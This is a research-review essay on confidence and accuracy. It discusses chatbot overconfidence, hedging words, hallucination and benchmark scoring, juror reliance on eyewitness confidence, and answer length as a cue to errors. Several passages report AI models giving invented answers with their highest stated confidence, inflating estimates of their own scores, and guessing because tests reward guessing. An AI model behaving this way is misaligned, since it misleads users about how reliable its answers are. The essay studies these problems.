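In a 2025 study in *Memory & Cognition*, Trent Cash, Daniel Oppenheimer and two colleagues tested whether people and chatbots notice when they have done badly. According to their interview in the Psychonomic Society's *The overconfidence of LLMs*, participants saw a few practice questions and estimated how many of the next 20 or so they would get right. They then answered those questions, rating their confidence each time. Afterward, without any feedback, they estimated how many they had got right.

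The tasks included predicting American football results and Oscar winners, identifying drawings, and answering trivia questions that the chatbots couldn't look up. People and chatbots both tended to be overconfident beforehand, but people lowered their estimates afterwards. Cash gives the example of someone who expects 18 right answers, gets 15, and then estimates that they got 16. He says the chatbots, if anything, became more overconfident.

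Google's Gemini was the most extreme case. Bittel reports in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* that it predicted it would identify an average of 10.03 out of 20 drawings, identified 0.93, and then estimated that it had identified 14.40. ChatGPT-4 identified 12.5, about as many as people did, so Gemini's result shouldn't be treated as typical of chatbots.

Oppenheimer suggests that people remember which questions felt hard, and that chatbots have no such feeling. The experiment shows that the chatbots' final estimates did not reflect how badly the task had gone, but it does not explain why. The chatbots may have computed low confidence in many individual answers without using it to estimate their total score.

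People and chatbots were both poor at judging which of their individual answers were right. For the football predictions, Cash, Oppenheimer and Christie (2024), in *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty*, reported gamma correlations of .05 to .24 between confidence and accuracy. Gamma compares the confidence given to right and wrong answers in pairs, one of each. Leaving out ties, a gamma of .24 means that the right answer had the higher confidence in 62% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. ChatGPT's average confidence on this task was still close to its accuracy, while people were slightly underconfident.

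The researchers collected the data over two years from free versions of the chatbots, all of which have since been replaced. They also chose tasks whose correct answers were hard to look up. The results may not hold for a current chatbot that can search for an answer and check it before replying.

### Words, refusals and numbers

The format of the answer can change how certain a model seems even when the evidence stays the same. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) used puzzles such as one in which a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, but not the white one, and the question is whether it is in the blue box. Nobody can tell from that information. If the puzzle also rules out the red box, the pencil must be in the blue one.

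The researchers gave one small model, Qwen3-4B, 300 puzzles without a definite answer and 150 with one. When the model completed a sentence about where the object was, and could write "is" or "might be," it wrongly expressed certainty on 14% of the puzzles without a definite answer. The figure was 27% when it could reply "I don't know" and 80% when it rated its confidence from 1 to 5, where the researchers counted anything below 5 as uncertain.

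The last figure may exaggerate the problem with numerical ratings. The model was asked for its confidence in "the answer to the yes/no question," but it didn't have to give that answer. A rating of 5 could mean it was certain the pencil was in the blue box, or certain the puzzle had no solution. Even so, a user who saw only the 5 couldn't tell which.

Mazzaccara and colleagues then identified 20 features, meaning recurring patterns in the model's internal activity, that were more active in uncertain puzzles and pushed the model to write "might" or "could." When they suppressed these features, answers that had correctly expressed uncertainty no longer did so. Suppressing 20 features associated with certainty had no effect on the definite answers.

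Researchers concluded that one language model expresses certainty by default and doubt only when a small group of its features is active enough. Strengthening those features corrected 32 of 34 answers whose wording was overconfident. It also led the model to decline to answer in 30 of the 82 cases where it should have, but it corrected only one of 241 numerical confidence ratings.

The researchers tested the model without the step-by-step reasoning that many current chatbots use, and they cite evidence that both reasoning and larger model size reduce overconfidence. So the percentages shouldn't serve as estimates for larger systems.

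### Whether a hedge keeps its meaning

A model that uses "probably" differently from most people could still be useful if it always used the word in the same way, because a regular user could learn what it meant. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether models are this consistent, using 13 models and 11 sets of questions.

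They estimated a model's internal confidence in each sentence by generating more answers to the same question and counting how many contradicted it:

internal confidence = 1 − (contradicting answers ÷ extra answers)

They then averaged these values over every sentence in which the model used a particular hedge. If "probably" appeared in 50 answers to trivia questions with an average internal confidence of 0.82, then "probably" would mean 0.82 for that model on trivia. The test is whether "probably" still means about 0.82 on other trivia questions, and then on questions of a different kind. The test doesn't depend on whether the answers are correct.

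The table shows four of the models. The two error columns give the average difference between a hedge's estimated meaning and the model's internal confidence in new sentences that contain it. "Spread" is the standard deviation of the hedges' meanings divided by their average, so a low value means the model used most hedges at about the same level of confidence. The last column gives the correlation between the order of the hedges on one set of questions and their order on another.

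| Model | Error, same kind of question | Error, different kind | Spread | Agreement in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 | .32 |
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.16 | .83 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 | .88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.29 | .46 |

Hedges were fairly stable within one kind of question, with errors of 0.08 to 0.16 across the 13 models. Every model's error was larger on a different kind of question, reaching 0.29. Someone who has learned what a chatbot means by "probably" in answers about films may therefore misread it in answers about medicine.

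Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest errors, but its hedges all mean nearly the same thing. This low spread makes each hedge easy to predict, so the small errors are not very impressive. It also gives users little reason to distinguish "likely" from "possibly."

Liu and Cohan found high agreement in order for GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B, but they had counted the absence of a hedge as another hedge. When they left out that category, agreement fell from .88 to .27 for Qwen3-32B and from .86 to .39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although it didn't fall for the small Qwen3-1.7B. Most of the models they report distinguished reliably between hedging and not hedging, but were much less consistent in their choice of words.

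The same hedge also tended to accompany higher internal confidence on sets of easy questions, which the model answered more accurately, than on sets of hard ones. When the researchers told four of the models that they had good insight into their own uncertainty, the hedges became even less distinct from one another.

Meyer and colleagues' results show a limitation of this method, which gives a model an internal confidence of 1 if it repeats the same mistake in every sample. Liu and Cohan can therefore show that a hedge doesn't consistently reflect how much a model's answers vary, but a different measure of internal confidence might give a somewhat better result. Their 13 models include GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which recently led the field but now have successors.

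### Confident inventions and useful signals

*Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence*, from the Association for Psychological Science, gives two possible explanations for why models might overstate their confidence. Nothing in their calculations might distinguish good answers from bad ones, or the calculations might contain that information but training might have taught the models to sound sure regardless. Two papers from March 2026 seem to support opposite explanations.

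*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) reports that four small models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, stated their highest confidence when they were making something up. The test set had 100 questions with known answers and 100 without, including questions about nonexistent people, fictional diseases and future events. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.28 to 0.36 across the models, where 0.5 is chance.

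This reversal misleads anyone who takes the stated confidence at face value, but the scores still contain information. A supervisor who knew about the reversal could invert the scale and get an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.72. Inverting the scale would fail on questions where confidence worked normally, so it would need to be tested on the relevant questions before anyone relied on it.

Mason and Anand also try to prove that nobody could reliably detect invented answers from text alone. They imagine asking a model what a 2021 study by a Dr. Yamamoto concluded, in one world where the study exists and another where it doesn't. A model given only the question must respond the same way in both worlds, so it can't be honest in both. But a real model's training data would probably differ between those worlds, and so could its response. The argument is strongest for obscure facts that barely appear in the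 training data.

Kumaran and colleagues found that models make some use of internal confidence. They had GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek and Qwen 80B answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions again and let the models decline. GPT-4o declined more often when it had been less confident the first time, as measured by its calibrated token probability. At about 77% confidence, it was equally likely to answer or decline. Confidence predicted its choice much better than the question's difficulty or wording did.

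To test cause and effect, the researchers changed Gemma's internal activity. They recorded the activity on 25 questions where the model had strongly preferred an answer to declining and 25 where it had not, then calculated the average difference between the two sets. On new questions, the model declined 28.2% of the time without any change, 7.0% when they added this difference to its activity, and 66.5% when they subtracted it. Most of the effect came from a shift in probability between the real answers and the option to decline.

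A model that uses its confidence to decide whether to answer may still use it poorly. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions, although every one had a correct option, and its accuracy on the rest rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. The researchers left a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, out of their analysis because it declined just 4%, so their conclusion applies only to models that declined more often.

The researchers also asked the models to rate their confidence in their own answers on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain." These ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well than token probabilities did, and the two measures correlated at only about .3 to .4. Yet the ratings helped predict when a model would decline to answer, even after the researchers controlled for token probability. A model's stated confidence can therefore help predict its behavior even if it is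 a poor guide to its accuracy.

The two papers conflict less than they appear to. In Mason and Anand's experiment, entropy, a measure of a model's internal uncertainty, distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions much better than the models' stated confidence did. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens, and it achieved an AUROC of 0.757 across the four models. The token probabilities therefore contained some information about whether a question was answerable that the stated confidence didn't convey, which fits what Kumaran and colleagues found.

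Citations are an exception, because the small models produced invented references with lower entropy than real ones. The models could easily imitate the format of a reference but not the details of a real one. Both stated confidence and entropy were misleading for citations, and only looking up the source would show whether a reference was real.

The experiments also used different questions and models. All of Kumaran and colleagues' questions included an answer in the prompt, while half of Mason and Anand's were about invented topics and had no answer. A better test would give the same large and small models both kinds of question, let them decline to answer, and record their token probabilities and stated confidence. If token probability fell on the invented topics while stated confidence stayed high, developers could try to train models to state confidence that reflects their token probabilities.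 If both stayed high, the models would need better information or an outside check.

### Why models guess

A model can also show uncertainty by declining to answer. *AA-Omniscience*, a test by the independent benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, measures how often models do this on 6,000 factual questions in six fields. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model fails to answer correctly, including those it declines.

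Even a very accurate model may guess often. In one set of results, Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5.1 one of the highest overall scores, 43, and found that it answered 67% of questions correctly. If the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model answered 24% wrongly and declined 9%. It would then have given a wrong answer to about 73% of the questions it didn't get right, which is its hallucination rate.

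A model can have a low rate without knowing much. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate in the same results, 1%, which it could achieve by declining to answer nearly every question it didn't know the answer to.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that ordinary tests encourage models to guess when they are unsure. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know," so a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than declining to answer. Students face the same incentive in exams that don't deduct marks for wrong answers.

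Suppose two models each know the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions. The first declines to answer the other 400, while the second guesses and gets 80 of them right. On a leaderboard that counts only accuracy, the second scores 68% and the first 60%, even though the second gave 320 wrong answers and the first gave none. If developers choose and train models to do well on such tests, they will tend to favor the one that guesses.

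Deducting points for errors changes the best strategy. If a wrong answer costs k points and p is the chance of being right, a guess is worth:

expected score = p − k(1 − p)

Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer, zero for declining to answer, and subtracts k points for a wrong answer. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is above zero only when p is greater than k ÷ (1 + k). The model should therefore answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right when the penalty is one point, and more than 90% likely when the penalty is nine. A test could state the penalty in its instructions so that models could adjust how often they decline to answer.

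Artificial Analysis deducts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. On its scale from −100 to 100, the second model in the example would score 36 and the first would score 60. When the test launched, only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, and Gemini 3 Pro led with 13. GPT-6 Astra later scored 44. If the 13 and the 44 come from different versions of the test, they aren't strictly comparable, because an October 2026 revision removed questions that had become too easy and lowered most models' scores.

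The published rates don't prove that scoring rules make models guess, since the models also differ in size, data and training methods. A direct test would train copies of one model under different penalties for wrong answers and compare how often they guessed. Penalties also work only when the grader knows the right answer. A person who rates a plausible reply without checking it can't penalize an error they haven't noticed.

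## How jurors weight a witness's confidence

For decades, psychologists warned courts that jurors give too much weight to a witness's confidence. To test that claim, researchers first need to know how much weight confidence deserves.

### What counts as too much weight

Jurors overweight confidence when they let it change their judgment more than its measured link with accuracy justifies. In the pooled lineup experiments described earlier, suspect identifications were 97.1% correct at the highest initial confidence and 63.7% correct at the lowest. If a juror knows that the lineup was fair, that half of suspects are guilty, and how confident the witness was at the time, they should be about 33 percentage points surer of the most confident witnesses than of the least confident ones. They would be overweighting confidence if the difference were 50 points and underweighting it if the difference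 were 10.

Ignoring other evidence is a different mistake from giving too much weight to a witness's confidence. A juror can give confidence the right weight and still overlook that the suspect was the only man in the lineup who fit the description. Telling this juror to trust confidence less would not solve the problem. Researchers have sometimes treated evidence of the first mistake as evidence of the second.

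It can be reasonable for jurors to consider a witness's confidence. In *Neil v. Biggers* (1972), the US Supreme Court listed the witness's certainty among five signs of a reliable identification, and Wixted and Wells argue that understanding initial confidence can help courts protect more innocent suspects and convict more guilty ones. Lebensfeld and Smalarz (2022), in *Cross-Examination Fails to Safeguard Against Feedback Effects on Eyewitness Testimony*, had 128 participants judge videotaped mock witnesses. Among witnesses who hadn't been told whether they were right, accurate ones rated their certainty at 7.5 out of 10 on average and mistaken ones at 5.1. Participants believed 70.4% of the accurate witnesses and 32.7% of the mistaken ones. They may have relied on other signs too, but confidence was a useful clue.

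### One factor out of ten

The best-known evidence against jurors comes from experiments that used a videotaped trial. *Juror Decision Making in Eyewitness Identification Cases* (Cutler, Penrod and Stuve, 1988) reports an experiment in which 321 college students watched the trial. *Eyewitness Expert Testimony and Jury Decisionmaking* (Penrod and Cutler, 1989) describes that experiment in more detail, along with a second one, published in 1990, in which 129 experienced jurors watched the same trial.

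The defendant was on trial for robbing a liquor store at gunpoint, and the main evidence was the clerk's identification of him. Practicing lawyers played the lawyers, and the trial lasted about 45 minutes. The researchers filmed 64 versions, changing ten details of the testimony. They varied whether the robber covered his hair, whether he showed his gun and whether he behaved violently. The clerk viewed the lineup after either two or 14 days, and in some versions she searched through mugshots first. The lineup had either six or 12 people, and the versions differed in whether these people resembled the robber, whether she heard them speak and whether the police told her that she could choose nobody. She testified that she was either 80% or 100% confident.

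Only the witness's confidence reliably changed the students' judgments. Across both experiments, 51% of the 450 participants voted to convict when she was completely confident, compared with 37% when she was 80% confident. On average, they put the chance that she was right at 67% and 60%, respectively.

The participants remembered the other details, generally recalling the conditions of the crime and the lineup with over 90% accuracy, and both lawyers had stressed those conditions in their closing arguments. The gun did affect the experienced jurors' judgments, but in the wrong direction. They thought the identification more likely to be correct when the robber had pointed a gun at the clerk (66%) than when he had hidden it (54%), although a visible weapon tends to worsen witnesses' memory for a face.

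The jurors do not seem to have assumed that the clerk had already allowed for a poor view or a long delay when she stated her confidence. The researchers tested this by asking jurors how likely an average person would be to make a correct identification in the same circumstances. The clerk's own confidence made no significant difference to the answers, as expected, but neither did any of the other nine details.

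The two experiments are strong evidence of insensitivity, since an unfair lineup can make even the most confident identifications less accurate and should have worried the jurors. The experiments are much weaker evidence that jurors overweight confidence. Penrod and Cutler conclude that jurors weigh confidence "disproportionately," meaning in comparison with the other nine details, and cite an average correlation of .25 between confidence and accuracy. If half of all witnesses were 80% confident, the other half were 100% confident, and half of all identifications were correct, a correlation of .25 would mean that 62.5% of the fully confident witnesses and 37.5% of the less confident ones were right, a gap of 25 points. The jurors' estimates differed by only 7 points. The comparison is rough, because the .25 comes from studies with a wider range of confidence, but it doesn't suggest that the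 jurors gave confidence too much weight.

### How large the effect is

*Eyewitness confidence and mock juror decisions of guilt* (Slane and Dodson, 2022) combined 35 studies from 20 published papers and seven theses or dissertations. Mock jurors found more confident witnesses more persuasive, by 0.21 to 0.36 standard deviations across verdicts, ratings of guilt and judgments of whether the witness was accurate. At the top of that range, the average juror who hears a confident witness is more convinced than about 64% of jurors who hear a less confident one, compared with 50% if confidence had no effect.

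Slane and Dodson call the effect modest. In verdicts, it would raise a 40% conviction rate to between 49% and 56%. The 14-point difference in Penrod and Cutler's experiments is about 0.32 on the same scale, so their result is typical. A difference this size could decide a close case, but it accounts for only 1 to 3% of the variation among jurors.

Earlier research had suggested that confidence mattered far more. In a 1979 experiment by Wells, Lindsay and Ferguson, it accounted for half of the variation in whether people believed a witness. Penrod and Cutler point out that experiments of that period rarely varied more than one or two things, so little else could explain differences in belief. A real trial also includes alibis, other witnesses and the defendant's own testimony.

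A large recent study seems to point the other way. For *Factoring the Role of Eyewitness Evidence in the Courtroom*, Garrett, Liu and colleagues (2020) showed trial videos to a national sample of 1,684 people. *Judging Eyewitness Evidence* (Garrett, 2020) reports that jurors' perceptions of the witness's confidence explained the vast majority of the differences in their verdicts, and that the type of crime and the race of the witness and defendant had no measurable effect.

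That result concerns jurors' own ratings of how confident the witness seemed. Someone who believes a witness for any reason, such as her manner or the story she tells, may also rate her as more confident. The rating would then predict the verdict without having caused it. Researchers avoid this problem when they assign the witness's stated confidence at random, and they usually find a smaller effect. The evidence therefore supports the claim that jurors respond to confidence more reliably than to most other signs of accuracy, but not the stronger claim that confidence is the main reason they convict.

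### The same weight at the lineup and at trial

Slane and Dodson expected confidence at trial to persuade jurors more than confidence at the identification. They found that the timing made no difference, and that it didn't matter whether the witness expressed confidence in words or as a number. Yet a statement of confidence made at a fair lineup is much better evidence, because praise, rehearsal and the prosecution can all raise a witness's confidence before trial.

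Jurors who give both statements the same weight must be misjudging at least one of them, and possibly both. In the pooled lineup experiments, the odds that an identification was correct were about 19 times higher at the highest initial confidence than at the lowest. The effects in the meta-analysis would multiply the odds of a conviction by only 1.5 to 1.9. Many of the mock trials compared witnesses with a smaller difference in confidence, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that jurors underweight initial confidence. Jurors may give too much weight to confidence that has grown since the lineup, even if it affects them only modestly.

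Jurors may also miss the most dependable signal of initial confidence. Pennekamp and Rubínová (2025), in *Effects of Jury Warnings on Perceptions of Eyewitness Credibility and Defendant Guilt*, had people read about a witness who viewed three lineups and expressed low, medium or high confidence in words after each decision. The mock jurors did not distinguish low from medium confidence. But in the Houston police lineups, medium-confidence identifications of suspects appeared considerably more accurate than low-confidence ones.

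### When jurors distrust a confident witness

Jurors consider whether a witness's confidence is justified. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, tested how a mistake affects a witness's credibility. In the first of their two experiments, which Lebensfeld (2022) describes in *Do Evaluators of Eyewitness Evidence Believe Highly Confident Eyewitnesses are Poorly Calibrated*, people read the testimony of a witness to a break-in, who was either certain or openly uncertain. They found the certain witness more credible if he made no mistakes, but the uncertain witness more credible if he got the time of the culprit's departure wrong.

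The second experiment compared two witnesses to a car accident. One was sure of everything, while the other was equally sure about the accident and the weather but less sure about what she had been doing earlier that day. Readers at first preferred the witness who was sure of everything, but no longer did after learning that both had been wrong about their earlier activities. Lebensfeld reports that the two witnesses then seemed about equally credible, while the British Psychological Society reports that readers preferred the more cautious one.

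In further experiments published in 2008, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney found that neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom people believed. They argue that people treat confidence as a sign of accuracy until they learn how well a particular speaker's confidence matches the facts. People also considered whether the mistake was reasonable. A confident witness who had misidentified a passenger regained her credibility when the passenger turned out to have an identical twin.

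This is a sensible way to treat a stranger's certainty, but jurors seldom have the information it requires. Readers in these experiments learned that the witness had made a confident mistake, but in many trials nobody can establish such a mistake, and the identification itself is in dispute. The jurors who heard Jennifer Thompson testify could not compare her certainty in court with her hesitation over the photographs, because they did not know she had hesitated.

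People also discount confident witnesses who had a poor view. Lebensfeld describes three studies with Laura Smalarz in which people read short accounts of crimes. Some accounts mentioned poor lighting, a long distance, a drunk witness or a disguised culprit. These details reduced belief in very confident witnesses more than in moderately confident ones, so readers believed both about equally often. The effect persisted when readers learned from a judge's instructions or an expert that confident witnesses are reliable even after a poor view, although the expert weakened it.

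Most experiments have found that confident identifications are about as accurate after a poor view as after a good one, so readers probably gave confidence too little weight here. Lebensfeld suspected that they thought a confident witness with a poor view must be overconfident. A further experiment reproduced the effect but did not support that explanation, possibly because the information meant to change readers' opinion of the witness's calibration did not change it.

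Jurors in Penrod and Cutler's study ignored a disguise, whereas readers in Lebensfeld's study took one into account, and the format of the testimony may be part of the reason. Hicks (2017), in *Stimulus Material Format Effects on Juror Sensitivity to Eyewitness Accuracy Factors*, compared earlier studies and found that people responded more to viewing conditions when they read testimony than when they watched it. Hicks then presented the same testimony as video, audio, a full transcript or a summary. People noticed, remembered and understood the viewing conditions in every format, but did not apply them equally to their verdicts. Real jurors watch and listen to testimony, so video experiments are probably the better guide to what happens in court.

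### More skeptical or more discerning

An attempt to correct jurors can make them less willing to believe witnesses in general, better at telling strong identifications from weak ones, or both. Suppose jurors convict in 60% of cases with a strong identification and 40% of those with a weak one. An instruction that reduces these figures to 40% and 23% has made jurors more skeptical, but in signal detection terms they are no better at telling the cases apart. An instruction that changes the figures to 70% and 30% has made them more discerning, and the average conviction rate stays at 50%. An experiment with only weak identifications can't distinguish the two effects, because convictions would fall either way.

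After the state supreme court's decision in *State v. Henderson*, New Jersey courts adopted detailed jury instructions on the weaknesses of eyewitness memory and how officers can steer a witness. For *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity*, Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson (2015) showed 335 people a 35-minute murder trial with either a weak or a strong identification. About one in ten voted to convict after the New Jersey instructions, compared with one in four after standard ones, according to Pacific Standard's *New Jersey's Eyewitness Testimony Instructions Work … Sort of*. The new instructions did not help jurors distinguish the weak identification from the strong one.

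*Henderson Instructions*, a study of 468 adults eligible for jury service, also found that the instructions made people more skeptical but no more discerning, and that the skepticism did not affect their verdicts. Garrett counts five studies of the instructions with broadly the same result. General warnings that a chatbot can make mistakes have a similar problem, since they don't indicate which answers to doubt.

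Whether general skepticism is an improvement depends partly on values. David Yokum, one of Papailiou's co-authors, called it "kind of an open question" in WGBH's *A Judge's Guidance Makes Jurors Suspicious of Any Eyewitness* (2016). Alan Zegas, a defense lawyer in one of the cases that led to the instructions, told WGBH the skepticism was definitely good, because the justice system would rather free a thousand guilty people than convict one innocent person.

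Suppose jurors can't tell guilty defendants from innocent ones, and 90% of defendants are guilty. Reducing the conviction rate from 25% to 10% would then spare 15 of every 100 defendants, on average 13.5 guilty and 1.5 innocent, or nine guilty people for each innocent one. Zegas would easily accept that ratio, and many other people might too. But an instruction that made jurors more discerning could protect the same number of innocent people while sparing fewer guilty ones.

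### What experts add

Penrod and Cutler describe an experiment designed to separate skepticism from discernment. It reused the liquor store trial with 538 students. The researchers combined several details into good conditions (no disguise, a hidden gun, a two-day delay and a neutral lineup instruction) or bad ones. In some versions a psychologist hired by the defense explained how such conditions affect memory, and the prosecutor then cross-examined him vigorously.

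Without expert testimony, the conditions changed verdicts by 0.20 standard deviations. When an expert described the research in words, the effect rose to 0.94. Jurors had become more discerning, but they were about as willing to convict overall as before. When the expert added percentages from experiments, the effect fell to 0.08, and the researchers had no clear explanation for the drop.

Lack of knowledge was only part of the problem. Jurors already knew that disguises and leading instructions make a witness more likely to be mistaken, but without the expert they barely used this knowledge in their verdicts. The expert seems to have helped them apply it to the case.

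The expert had also told jurors that confidence is only weakly related to accuracy, as most psychologists then believed. Jurors who heard the version in words then trusted the fully confident clerk 0.45 standard deviations less than the 80% confident one. This was an overcorrection even in 1989. If the clerk had stated her confidence immediately after a fair lineup, trusting her less for being fully confident would have been a worse mistake than ignoring confidence altogether.

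Who calls the expert may also matter. In another experiment with 290 students, 57% voted to convict when they received no advice, compared with 30% when the judge introduced a court-appointed expert. That expert gave the same testimony as the defense's expert, but made jurors more skeptical without significantly improving their discernment. Only the arrangement in which the prosecution hired an opposing expert significantly improved discernment, and 42% voted to convict. These percentages are imprecise because the six conditions averaged fewer than 50 students each. The experiment also tested the Telfaire instructions, an older set named after a 1972 case, which did not help. They list factors to consider without explaining how much each one matters.

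### What cross-examination reveals

Lawyers can question a witness about anything that may have inflated her confidence. *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error* gives three conditions for this questioning to work: the lawyer must know what makes identifications unreliable, the jurors must understand why those factors matter, and the jurors must be able to apply that knowledge to the case. Penrod and Cutler's jurors failed mainly at applying it.

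In a 1979 experiment by Wells and colleagues, observers could more easily tell accurate witnesses from mistaken ones after hostile questioning designed to produce contradictions than after gentle, open-ended questioning. Those witnesses had not received feedback on their choices, though.

Lebensfeld and Smalarz tested cross-examination on 128 witnesses. An experimenter had told half of them, "Good job! You got the guy." Under questioning, all the witnesses who had heard this admitted it, and 92% eventually conceded that it might have influenced their testimony. Half of the observers saw the cross-examination.

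| | Accurate witnesses believed | Mistaken witnesses believed |
|---|---|---|
| No praise, no cross-examination | 66% | 36% |
| No praise, cross-examination | 75% | 30% |
| Praise, no cross-examination | 64% | 53% |
| Praise, cross-examination | 72% | 61% |

Among praised witnesses, observers believed accurate ones 11 percentage points more often than mistaken ones, with or without cross-examination. The small rises in belief after cross-examination could easily be due to chance. Praise made observers worse at telling accurate witnesses from mistaken ones, though they still rated the accurate ones as somewhat more credible. This weakening supports the earlier finding by Smalarz and Wells, which Smalarz's dissertation had failed to reproduce.

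The observers learned about the praise but probably did not know how much difference it makes. The lawyer mentioned research on feedback but left the witness to say whether it applied to her, which she had no way of knowing. Real cross-examinations would probably reveal less, because these witnesses testified minutes after the lineup and remembered exactly what the experimenter had said.

### Giving jurors a reason

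Garrett and his colleagues tested jury instructions about the difference between a witness's confidence at the lineup and in court. They recruited 1,614 adults for two experiments. In the first, the witness said in court that she was "one hundred percent sure" but recalled that she had not been sure at the lineup. Some participants heard a judge explain that memory does not improve over time and that the lineup gives the best information about confidence. They were half as likely to convict as people who heard no instructions. Simply telling jurors to disregard courtroom confidence made no meaningful difference, and neither did a Massachusetts instruction that confidence alone may not be reliable.

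This experiment included only a weak identification, so it could not show whether jurors had become more discerning. The second experiment, later published in *Sensitizing Jurors to Eyewitness Confidence Using "Reason-Based" Judicial Instructions* (Garrett, Crozier and colleagues, 2023), added a witness who had been confident both times. The instructions that gave reasons helped participants distinguish between the two witnesses. For verdicts, the improvement was significant only when the judge said jurors "should," rather than "may," discount courtroom confidence.

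Pennekamp and Rubínová's warnings about confidence, by contrast, had no effect on mock jurors. One warning was not specific, and the others were about the general link between confidence and accuracy and about the different ways people interpret words for confidence. Garrett's instructions were probably easier to apply because jurors had to make a single comparison and were told which side of it to trust.

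Garrett would rather bar witnesses from identifying the defendant in court. By then the defendant is sitting beside his lawyer, so pointing him out barely tests the witness's memory. When Garrett and his colleagues removed the courtroom identification from a mock trial, guilty votes fell if the witness had been less confident at the lineup than she would have been in court. Courts in Massachusetts and Connecticut already forbid a courtroom identification if a judge has excluded the earlier one as unduly suggestive.

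## How users read confidence into fluent AI answers

Jurors hear a witness say how sure she is, but chatbot users often get no statement of confidence, as in the Mount Misen ropeway example. They have to infer it from how the answer reads. One cue is fluency, which is how easily someone produces an answer or how easily a listener understands it. Fluency is a reasonable cue among people because a speaker who knows the answer usually gives it faster and stumbles less than one who is guessing.

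### Why a quick answer suggests a good memory

*Decision time and confidence predict choosers' identification performance in photographic showups* gives a signal detection account in which a face that closely matches a strong memory should lead to an accurate, confident and fast identification. A related theory treats the decision as a race, in which evidence builds up for each face in a lineup until one has enough to be chosen. Evidence for the offender's face builds quickly if the witness remembers him well, but otherwise it builds slowly for several faces and she is more likely to pick an innocent person.

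*Comparing the strength of the confidence-accuracy versus response time-accuracy relationship* compared confidence and response speed as indicators of accuracy in a pilot and three main experiments with students. In each of about 40 rounds, participants saw a face for a few seconds at most, did another task for a minute or two, and then viewed a lineup or a single photograph. In the first main experiment, the accuracy of suspect identifications ranged from 64% to 96% depending on confidence, but only from 78% to 91% depending on speed. In the third, which used blurry and grainy photographs as well as clear ones, the range for speed narrowed to 76% to 79%. When participants rejected the lineup, speed was little or no guide to whether they were right.

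One result fits the theory poorly. Participants who saw a face for five seconds remembered it better than those who saw it for one second, so they should also have identified it faster, but overall they didn't. Wrong identifications were still slower than right ones.

No single cutoff separates fast identifications from slow ones. In an earlier experiment by Brewer and colleagues, the time limit that best separated right from wrong identifications was 13 seconds when the test came immediately and 36 seconds when it came 15 minutes later. Jennifer Thompson's five minutes would be slow by either standard, but 20 seconds would be slow by the first and fast by the second. Speed is still worth recording, since *Confidence and response time as indicators of eyewitness identification* (2019) found that it adds some information beyond confidence, both in the laboratory and in real cases.

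### Speed, polish and length in a model's reply

When a language model answers directly, it does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, whether it gives one next word nearly all the probability or spreads it across several. The user's wait depends mainly on the length of the reply, the hardware and how many other people are using the service. A direct answer's speed is therefore very weak evidence of whether it is right.

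Polished writing is also a poor guide to whether an AI answer is correct. Training on large amounts of well-written text teaches a model to write grammatical, well-organized sentences on almost any subject, even when its facts are wrong. Suppose 99% of a model's correct answers are smoothly written, and so are 98% of its wrong ones. The likelihood ratio is 1.01, so smooth writing should leave a reader's opinion of the answer almost unchanged. Readers find it hard to stop relying on smooth writing because, in a person, it usually comes from the same years of study as knowledge of the subject.

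Models that write out their reasoning before they answer show something like hesitation. In *U-Space* (2026), the typical reasoning behind a wrong answer was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as that behind a right one, depending on the set of questions. But the lengths overlapped too much to tell from length alone whether a particular answer was right.

Hard questions could explain some of the difference, because they need more reasoning and also produce more errors. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) therefore compared attempts at the same question by ten models, and longer attempts were still less accurate. The share of reasoning steps in abandoned lines of thought predicted errors better than length did. *Know When to Stop* (2026) similarly found more unproductive self-doubt in wrong attempts than in right ones of about the same length. Such reasoning is fairly similar to that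 of a witness who keeps going back and forth between two faces.

A user would need to know the model well to tell whether a very long wait is a warning sign. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted each model's solutions to a set of math problems into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy peaked at 93% in the fairly short groups and fell to 44% in the longest, so a very long wait would be a serious warning. Qwen3-30B-Thinking was still right 84% of the time in its longest group, only a few points below its best, so the same wait would mean almost nothing.

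The same problem arises when the questions change. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that output length separated right from wrong answers very well within one math competition, with an AUROC of 0.965, but that of the signals tested, it transferred least well to other tasks. A developer can measure how length relates to accuracy for one model and one kind of question, but a user who asks about subjects as different as a train, a rash and a tax form can't.

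Even more sophisticated measures may work because they track length. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) examined a method that averages a model's token-by-token confidence over long stretches of its reasoning and discards attempts in which this average drops too low. The researchers had one small model attempt each of 500 math problems 16 times. Ranking the attempts by length alone worked at least as well, and the confidence score added nothing once they accounted for length. A longer attempt gives the average more chances to dip, even if nothing has gone wrong.

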